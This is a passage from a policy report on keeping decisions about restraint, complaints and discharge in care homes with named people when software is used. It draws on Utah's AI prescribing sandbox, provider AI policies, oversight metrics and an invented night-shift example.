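Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, is sceptical of the whole approach. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 documents from around the world, including 23 passed or proposed laws, that set out how people should oversee government algorithms. His argument runs:

1. These policies allow a government to use an algorithm as long as a person oversees its decisions.
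2. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably do this.
3. The policies therefore make faulty tools look acceptable without fixing them.
4. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the worker who was supposed to catch it.

Green wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in a decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the tool until it had approval. He does not want governments to drop human oversight or algorithms altogether.

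The Colorado trial weakens the general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. It is also the kind of evidence Green would ask for before anyone used the tool. No comparable trial of restraint software seems to exist. Until one does, a provider that tells a regulator "the nurse always decides" identifies who will take the blame but gives little reason to think the nurse will catch the software's errors.

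Even when a person makes the decision, a care home still needs to judge the software. If a tool flags calm Black patients more often than other calm patients, the home should reject or fix it, even if a conscientious nurse reviews every flag.

### Name the decision, not the technology

Some rules don't cover the software at all. Australia's Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission does not allow its AI tools to make decisions without human intervention. But its AI statement, updated in July 2026, uses an international definition under which an AI system "infers" its outputs, and expressly excludes automation that follows pre-set instructions. The statement would therefore not cover a fixed formula like the IAT or a program that closed a complaint after three unanswered calls, though other law might still govern the program.

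Compare two versions of a rule for care homes:

- "The home must not use AI to decide on restraint."
- "Only a clinician who has assessed the resident in person may decide that restraint is necessary, whatever software the home uses."

The first version can lead to an argument about whether the software is AI, which a supplier will usually win against a family. The second applies to a spreadsheet, a timer and a language model alike, so it won't need rewriting when the technology changes. The family can also see from it whom to ask.

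Software can settle a matter well before the formal decision, which makes it hard to specify which decisions a rule should cover. nH Predict, for example, could do this by helping to set review dates. Giving a complaint low priority can be as final as rejecting it. The rule therefore has to list these earlier steps too, and regulators will probably miss some at first.

A rule that keeps decisions with people must also allow machines that only carry out a person's decision. For example, a timer that locks the courtyard at hours set in Mr Brown's behaviour support plan only applies a decision already made in the plan. The useful test is whether a person decided on this restriction, for this resident, before the machine acted.

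### A rule that works in one direction

Requiring a person at every step would be slow, and much of the work is harmless. Under a one-way rule, software could lift a restriction, approve a request or escalate a concern on its own, but could never impose a restriction, refuse a request or close a concern. Fire alarms that release electrically locked doors already work this way, as do the American state laws that require a doctor for denials but not for approvals.

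The rule exists because the two kinds of mistake harm different people. A mistaken approval usually costs the provider or funder money, and staff can often correct it the next day. A resident who is wrongly refused loses a home, some freedom or a fair hearing, and may be unable to object.

The rule works well for complaints and payment, but it breaks down in some cases where the generous answer is itself dangerous.

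| What the software does | What could go wrong | A safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocks the front door when consent to locking it runs out | A woman with dementia walks into traffic at 2 am | Software warns staff days earlier, and a person reviews the restriction before it ends |
| Opens Mr Brown's door when his score falls | He hits his neighbour again | Software calls a nurse to come at once |
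| Approves a family's request for bed rails | The family gets a yes and the resident gets a restraint | Treat the approval as a restriction |
| Approves a patient's request to go home | Nobody at home can help her to the toilet | A clinician checks the arrangements with her |
| Sends every allegation to the home's manager | The carer learns who complained | A person checks who will see the complaint |

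The rule should depend on the effect on the resident, since approving something can mean restraining someone, as with the bed rails. The locked door is more difficult because if software may not open it and no nurse comes, the home is holding someone without authority. The software should then alert someone more senior and record how long the resident waited. A provider could also claim that every lock is too dangerous for software to open, so the behaviour support plan should state the danger in advance, in terms specific to the resident.

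Automating only the favourable answers can also affect the people whose cases are left for human reviewers, as it may have done when UnitedHealthcare tested automatic approvals. A reviewer who knows that software has already approved the easy cases may assume that the rest are weak.

### Utah lets software decide within a short list

Utah has gone further than a one-way rule by letting software make some medical decisions while the state reduces human review in stages. Under a regulatory sandbox, the state agrees not to enforce certain professional rules against a company for one specified service. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the programme, describes it as a 12-month test and says an agreement is not an endorsement. The agreements do not protect companies from lawsuits or lower the professional standard of care, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands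 AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

The first pilot began in January 2026 with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The AI can renew only drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, and it cannot renew controlled substances, pain medication, stimulants for attention-deficit disorders or injections (Mondaq, *Testing The Boundaries Of Artificial Intelligence In Care Delivery*). A clinician reviews the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the software works alone and reviewers check a random sample of about 10% (Dinsmore, *The Chatbot Will See You Now*). The AI can also pass a case to a doctor (Semafor, *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions*, 2026).

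In October the state announced three more pilots. One company's AI drafts home exercise plans for pelvic floor problems, and another's renews existing prescriptions but cannot start a drug or change a dose. The third, from Nolla Health, issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. It scores photographs of the patient's face and chooses from a short list of creams and other topical drugs. In the first stage, two physicians review every prescription before it goes to a pharmacist. In the second stage the software sends prescriptions directly and physicians review all of them afterwards, and in the last stage they check a sample of at least 10%, according to Holland & Knight.

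To move to a stage with less review, Nolla's software must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and must not miss any case that it should have sent to a physician immediately. This is a much clearer condition than "a human stays in the loop". But the reviewers can see what the AI chose, which may influence their answers. Suppose the software is wrong in 10% of cases, and reviewers accept half of its wrong answers, as Choudhury's participants did. If they also accepted all its correct answers, they would agree with it 95% of the time, enough to meet the agreement requirement. Comparing the software with physicians who prescribed without seeing its choice would be more reliable.

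Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They complained that the state had not consulted the board, and warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) and did not suspend the pilot. Green's proposal would have required public review before the pilot started.

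The board's warning also applies to the one-way rule. The renewal tools can approve or escalate but cannot change treatment. If a care home used one for Mr Brown's risperidone, each approval would still extend a chemical restraint without anyone reassessing him. The refill tools in Utah are for people who ask for their own medicine. A similar tool in a care home would need to exclude any drug that staff use to influence behaviour.

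Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, criticises the staged design because human review becomes occasional instead of continuous. Reviewing a 10% sample can show that the software is getting worse, and so protect later patients, but it does nothing for nine in ten of the patients who receive a wrong prescription in the meantime. For acne this may be acceptable, since the patient asked for the cream, can stop using it and can message a physician through the app.

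A locked-in resident can do none of those things. Staged testing would also measure the wrong thing for restraint, because software that agreed with a home's staff 95% of the time would show only that it restrained people as readily as they did. Utah's method would suit the parts of complaint handling that have a checkable answer, such as refunding the price of a lost cardigan up to a fixed amount, with staff reviewing every payment at first and fewer as the results came in.

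## How can a care provider keep these decisions with people in practice?

A care provider can reserve decisions on restraint, complaints and discharge for people by writing that rule into its own policies, without a new law. Care companies, software makers, trade associations and councils have begun to publish AI policies. The five compared below all promise that people will stay in charge, but none mentions restraint or discharge, or covers residents' complaints about their care.

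### What current policies reserve

Salutem Care and Education's *Responsible and Ethical AI Use Policy* (2025) applies to the British company's care homes, supported living and education services. It bans AI from making autonomous decisions in safeguarding, clinical and staffing matters, and defines human oversight as a qualified professional reviewing AI output before it influences a decision. The ban would probably cover a decision to give a sedative, which is a clinical matter, but might not cover locking a courtyard or giving a resident notice to leave. The policy also covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, so it may not apply to a sensor system that scores residents for risk.

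The *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) of Helping Hands, a British home care company, is broader. It requires a person to be involved in any decision that affects someone's care or services, and leaves final decisions to "human staff". In principle this covers restraint, complaints and discharge, but "human staff" could mean a carer, a scheduler or a director. Under another clause, staff should treat AI output as advisory "unless proven otherwise", but the clause does not specify who judges the proof.

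In its *Responsible AI Statement*, updated in April 2026, Person Centred Software says it plans tools for care services that predict falls and deterioration, and promises that care teams can challenge or override their output. Whether a team can do so in practice depends on how the home sets up the product and how busy the shift is, and the company controls neither. The company also promises not to enable monitoring without the "informed consent and understanding" of the people affected. It is hard to see how monitoring a resident with advanced dementia could meet that standard.

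LeadingAge Illinois' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use*, a template for American providers, bans decisions about care or service "without human review". A review can come after the event, so a home could let software confine a resident overnight and have a manager read the log on Monday. The template gives residents the right to know when AI is used in their care and to opt out of AI that is not essential. It leaves a blank for the name of whoever approves each use.

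English councils often share wording in their guidance on AI in adult social care. Procedures Online's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care*, a template for council manuals, calls for "careful consideration and human oversight" in decisions and ends with an instruction to add details of local AI tools. Sutton Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* (2026) repeats the text but lists no tools. Chapters that Wokingham Council, Bromley Council and Islington Council added in spring 2026 open with the same words.

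| Policy | What it keeps for people | Who decides | Nearest it comes to restraint, complaints or discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salutem Care and Education | Safeguarding, clinical and staffing decisions | "Qualified professionals" | Bans staff from using AI to write their own grievances |
| Helping Hands | Any decision affecting care, employment or services | "Human staff" | Nothing |
| Person Centred Software | Decisions that its predictions inform | "Care teams" | A promise about consent to monitoring |
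| LeadingAge Illinois | Decisions about care or service, through review | Nobody named | Residents may report grievances about AI to management |
| Sutton Council | Decisions in general, through "human oversight" | Nobody named | Nothing |

"Human oversight" can mean different things. England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), does not allow AI to replace human decision-making. But in CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, human oversight means that providers continuously monitor and evaluate AI outputs and processes. Salutem's policy requires people to check decisions before they take effect, whereas a manager might meet CQC's description just by studying weekly reports. In Scotland, *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace, 2026) asks for "appropriate human oversight" of decisions affecting people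 but does not define "appropriate".

*Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) summarises discussions with software suppliers, sector bodies and a meeting of 54 people from councils and social care roles. Contributors widely supported a "human in the loop" but asked what meaningful review looks like in a busy service, and whether AI belongs in mental capacity and deprivation of liberty decisions at all. These views come from informal conversations, not a survey.

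The Department of Health and Social Care's national guidance, *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), sets out best practice for providers, including on sensors and care planning tools. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), issued jointly with the health department in November, is non-statutory and, according to News Anyway's *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (2026), mainly addresses councils.

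Some providers already write much more specific rules for restraint than for AI. The *Behaviour Support and Restrictive Practices Policy and Procedure* of Kyeema, an Australian disability provider, names the officer who authorises restrictive practices. It requires an interim behaviour support plan within a month of first use, a full plan within six months and a review every year. An AI policy could refer to the same officer and deadlines.

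### A policy that names the decider

The policy below combines the better parts of existing policies with the evidence on when people overrule software. No provider seems to have tested one like it, and its times are suggestions. It starts from the decisions and applies regardless of which software the home uses.

| Reserved decision | Who decides | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting, extending or tightening a restriction | The nurse in charge, after seeing the resident, or a prescriber for medication | A senior clinician from another home |
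| Giving a complaint low priority, rejecting it or closing it | A complaints lead who does not manage the staff concerned | A director from outside the home |
| Giving notice to leave, or refusing to take a resident back from hospital | The home's manager, after a clinician has examined the resident | A director, with advice from an outside clinician |

Consent and the other legal conditions on restraint still apply. Each role needs a named deputy on the rota, because many restraint decisions come up while the manager is asleep.

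The order in which staff see things matters too. For restraint, it would be:

1. The software reports facts, such as who has left their room, where they are and when they left.
2. The nurse goes to the resident.
3. She records what she saw, what she tried, what she has decided and why.
4. The software then shows its score, the reasons for it and how often such scores have been wrong in this home.
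5. She confirms or changes her decision. If she moves to a more restrictive one, she must give a new fact about the resident and phone a second person, because a score alone is not a reason.

A complaints lead would likewise read the original letter before seeing any severity rating. A manager considering discharge would read the clinician's findings before any predicted length of stay.

Writing down a view before seeing the score will not stop everyone from deferring to the score, as the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues showed. But the home would at least have a record of the nurse's view, and could see when a score changed it. Software should always show facts about immediate danger, such as an open door onto a road, immediately.

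No default should restrict anyone, so the form opens with nothing selected. A restriction never starts or renews because a timer ran out, and a complaint never closes because the family has not replied. Staff do not put a predicted discharge date in a letter or a performance target.

In an emergency, anyone on shift may act at once to prevent serious harm, using the least restriction for the shortest time. Software may call for help but may not declare an emergency. The nurse in charge sees the resident within 15 minutes and either ends the restriction or takes responsibility for it. If the restriction lasts an hour, the on-call manager joins the decision. Staff tell the family or substitute decision-maker as soon as practicable and write the record before the shift ends. Two emergencies in a month for the same resident should prompt a review of the resident's plan, because the home could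 have foreseen the second one.

Notice to residents should come twice. Salutem tells families in advance which AI tools it uses, for what purpose and how staff check the output. When the home makes a reserved decision, it should also give the resident and their representative a short letter that covers:

- who decided, and when that person saw the resident
- what the software showed them, and whether it changed their mind
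- how to appeal

A resident who cannot use a letter needs someone to explain it in person, probably more than once. Australian providers have a further reason to prepare, because from December 2026 privacy law requires organisations to be open about automated decision-making that significantly affects people, according to HelloCare's *AI use for progress notes is causing serious privacy and clinical risks* (2026).

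LeadingAge Illinois sends residents' concerns about AI to management, who may have bought the tool or relied on it. An appeal should go to someone who did not use the tool in the case and does not report to the person who did. The reviewer should see the resident, or read the original complaint, before looking at any score. They should answer restraint appeals by the next day and discharge appeals before the resident is moved.

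Outside bodies can be too slow to help the resident. In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *HC-One Ltd (24 014 855b)*, a woman complained about her brother's discharge from hospital, his care in a home and the handling of her concerns. The ombudsman upheld parts of all three complaints, but her brother had already died.

### Terms for the supplier

A home cannot follow this policy if its software does not allow it. Suppliers' public promises help a little. Digital Care Hub, which supports English care providers with technology, lists a pledge by suppliers on responsible AI. A home can rely on such promises much more safely if it writes them into the contract:

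- The home can switch off any function that restricts, refuses or closes by itself, and can hide scores until staff have written their note.
- The supplier provides error rates for services like this one, broken down by group. Person Centred Software promises to test its models across different groups, so a home could ask for the results.
- The supplier reports known faults, as Helping Hands requires. It also warns the home before changing a model, and the home may delay the change.
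- The system logs what each member of staff saw and when, and the home keeps the log if it changes supplier.
- The contract sets out who pays if a fault harms a resident. McLaughlin and colleagues tell Scottish organisations to consider liability terms with suppliers fully.
- Staff can still reach care plans and call for help when the system is down.

### What to measure

Helping Hands audits its policy partly by checking a sample of AI decisions for human sign-off. This would catch a missing signature but not a nurse who signs everything. More useful measures would be:

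| Measure | How to calculate it | What should worry the home |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Share of final decisions that differ from what the software suggested | Close to zero, or very different between shifts |
| Changes of mind | Decisions that changed after the score appeared, counted in each direction | Most changes lead to more restriction |
| Time per decision | Time from the alert to the signed decision, and whether the nurse visited the resident | Decisions signed in seconds, or from the office |
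| Errors caught in drills | Share of deliberately wrong scores that staff reject in practice cases | Staff accept most of them |
| Outcomes by group | Restrictions, rejected complaints and notices to leave, by ethnicity, sex, diagnosis and who pays | Gaps that residents' needs do not explain |

A home can have a high override rate even when the software is changing many decisions. Suppose the software rates 100 residents as high risk. Before seeing the ratings, nurses decide to restrict 20 of them. After seeing the ratings, they decide to restrict 12 more and no longer restrict one of the original 20. The home has now restricted 31 people, and 69 of the 100 final decisions still go against the software's rating. An inspector who looked only at the override rate would think it healthy, although the software had raised the number of restrictions by more than half. The files to read first are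 those of the 12 residents whose restrictions were added after nurses saw the ratings.

Deliberately wrong scores should never be used in live care, only in training. Helping Hands already plans drills in checking AI output, so it could include some wrong scores and count how many staff notice them.

Small homes will struggle to compare outcomes between groups because they have few cases. Suppose staff restrict residents after 30% of alerts, and ten alerts in a year concern Black residents. Even if staff treated everyone alike, there would be about a 15% chance that they restricted the resident in five or more of those ten cases. A company with many homes should pool its figures, while a single home should read all ten records.

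None of these numbers should become a target, because staff could raise an override rate by rejecting scores at random. The home should also count things that residents would miss if they lost them, and hours spent outdoors would be a reasonable start. Barratt (2025), in *What kind of intelligence belongs in aged care?*, warns that many AI tools maximise what is easy to measure, such as falls avoided, while comfort and autonomy are harder to count.

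### One night shift

In England, 43% of care providers used monitoring equipment with sensors, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey* (2026). The following example is invented.

Mrs Kaya, who is 84 and has dementia, lives in a home with one nurse and two care assistants on duty at night. The front door locks from 10 pm to 6 am. The home's manager recorded the reasons in her care plan, and the council authorised the arrangement. The plan allows no other restriction. At 2.10 am she puts on her coat and tries the front door.

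| Time | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | Tells staff that Mrs Kaya is at the front door. Rates her risk as high but does not show the rating yet | The nurse is giving another resident pain relief and sends a care assistant |
| 2.12 | Locks nothing else | The assistant finds Mrs Kaya anxious to collect her son from school, and walks with her |
| 2.20 | Opens a blank note | The nurse arrives and checks for pain and signs of infection. Mrs Kaya needs the toilet and is hungry |
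| 2.30 | Transcribes the nurse's spoken note | The nurse decides against any new restriction and says why |
| 2.31 | Shows the high rating, with two reasons: four nights of broken sleep and two earlier attempts at the door | The nurse keeps her decision and asks for a GP visit about the sleep |

The note takes less than a minute to dictate. Mrs Kaya wanted her son, calmed down after toast and a walk, and is safe behind a door that is already locked. An assistant will look in at three and four o'clock. The score still helped, because the nurse had not known about the four bad nights.

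At 2.45 another resident falls, and both assistants have to help the nurse lift him, so nobody is free to watch Mrs Kaya. Locking her in her room would be quick, but staff can't do it through the software. The nurse asks her to sit in the armchair outside the man's room, where the staff can see her through the open door.

If Mrs Kaya had headed for the stairs instead, staff could have closed the corridor door under the emergency rule. The nurse would then have to record the true reason, that three people were busy with a fall. Writing "agitated" would blame Mrs Kaya for a staffing problem and could mislead later versions of the software. CQC lists lack of staff or time among the reasons people in care lose access to visitors, friends or food.

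The next morning, a deputy manager who was not on shift overnight reads the nurse's note and then the score. She checks that the council's authorisation for the front door is still valid and phones Mrs Kaya's son. The GP reviews her medicines and looks for an infection. The deputy updates the care plan to include a snack and a trip to the toilet at 1 am, and a walk each afternoon. She counts 11 alerts from the night, eight of which needed no response, and asks the supplier whether the sensors are too sensitive. She also tells the manager that one fall left nobody free for the other residents, which is a problem with the rota.

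### Cost, delay and unapproved chatbots

One nurse may not be able to do all this, and CQC accepts that AI and the need for human oversight can add to workload. Most of the extra work probably comes from the alerts. A 40-bed home might get about nine false flags a day, and checking them at five minutes each would take more than five hours a week. If the home also made two decisions a week to restrict someone, recording them at 15 minutes each would take half an hour. Cutting false alarms would therefore save far more time than dropping the written reasons. The National Council on Aging's *New Research Outlines the Promises and Risks of AI Use* (2026) found similar problems in American home care, where false alarms waste time and poorly integrated tools add tasks and stress.

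AI can also save time elsewhere. According to News Anyway, Swindon council's pilot of an AI tool cut the time for writing up a social care assessment from four hours to one and a half. It also shortened the assessment conversation from 90 minutes to 30, which is a gain only if people could still say everything they needed to. A care home's records are shorter than a council's assessments, so a home would probably save less time.

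The objection that this policy causes delay is weaker, because the emergency rule lets staff act at once and the policy mainly slows down non-urgent restrictions. A small home may have no senior clinician elsewhere to hear appeals, but it could share one with other small providers.

Staff may also use tools the policy does not cover, which is a harder problem. Birdie, which sells software to home care agencies, surveyed British agencies in 2026 and found that 70% use AI. Of those, 63% use ChatGPT and a third have nothing in writing about how they use AI. Around half of all agencies use consumer tools for care planning and risk assessment. Birdie has an interest in these findings because it sells an alternative.

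Bans do not reliably work either. In a December 2025 survey of 518 American health workers and administrators, 17% had used an unauthorised AI tool at work, and one in ten had used one for direct patient care (Fierce Healthcare, *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*). Wolters Kluwer (2026), which commissioned the survey and sells AI tools, reports that 45% of these users mainly wanted to work faster. Baker writes in a British opinion piece, *Your GP is probably using ChatGPT. The NHS needs to clamp down*, that almost a quarter of GPs ignore bans on chatbots. She works for another AI company, and GPs may behave differently from care staff.

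HelloCare reports that nurses and carers in Australian aged care who are less confident in English use ChatGPT to phrase their progress notes, and that the notes sometimes describe the wrong care as a result. A consultant who works with more than 40 providers told the site she had heard of more than one investigation into privacy breaches involving these tools. Her account is second-hand, but her explanation of why staff use them is plausible.

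Staff could defeat the policy without anyone noticing by using a chatbot on their own phones. At 3 am a tired nurse might paste Mrs Kaya's notes into one and ask whether to give a sedative. She would then have a recommendation before writing down her own view, and the home's log would not show it. A chatbot can also write a fluent reason for any decision she makes, so the home should expect each reason to include something only a person who saw the resident would know, such as the coat or the toast.

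Helping Hands bans staff from putting personal data into unapproved AI tools and warns that breaches may lead to dismissal. A ban is necessary, because the data belong to residents. But Lacey's contributors recognised that withholding AI may drive unmanaged use, and staff who fear for their jobs are unlikely to admit to it. A provider has better options alongside the ban:

- Give staff an approved tool inside the records system that transcribes and translates, so that a nurse can dictate her reason in her first language. Keep the original beside the translation.
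- Ask for short notes, since every extra box is a reason to paste.
- Add a question to each reserved decision about whether the nurse consulted any other tool, and do not punish a first honest "yes".
- Train staff on realistic cases. Nextt's *AI Policy Induction*, from an Australian disability provider, asks staff to judge a practitioner who pastes a progress note, with the person's name and NDIS number visible, into Microsoft Copilot.

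The answer to that exercise may differ between employers. Salutem, for example, lists Copilot among its approved tools. Agency nurses who work for several providers need to hear each home's rule at the start of the shift.
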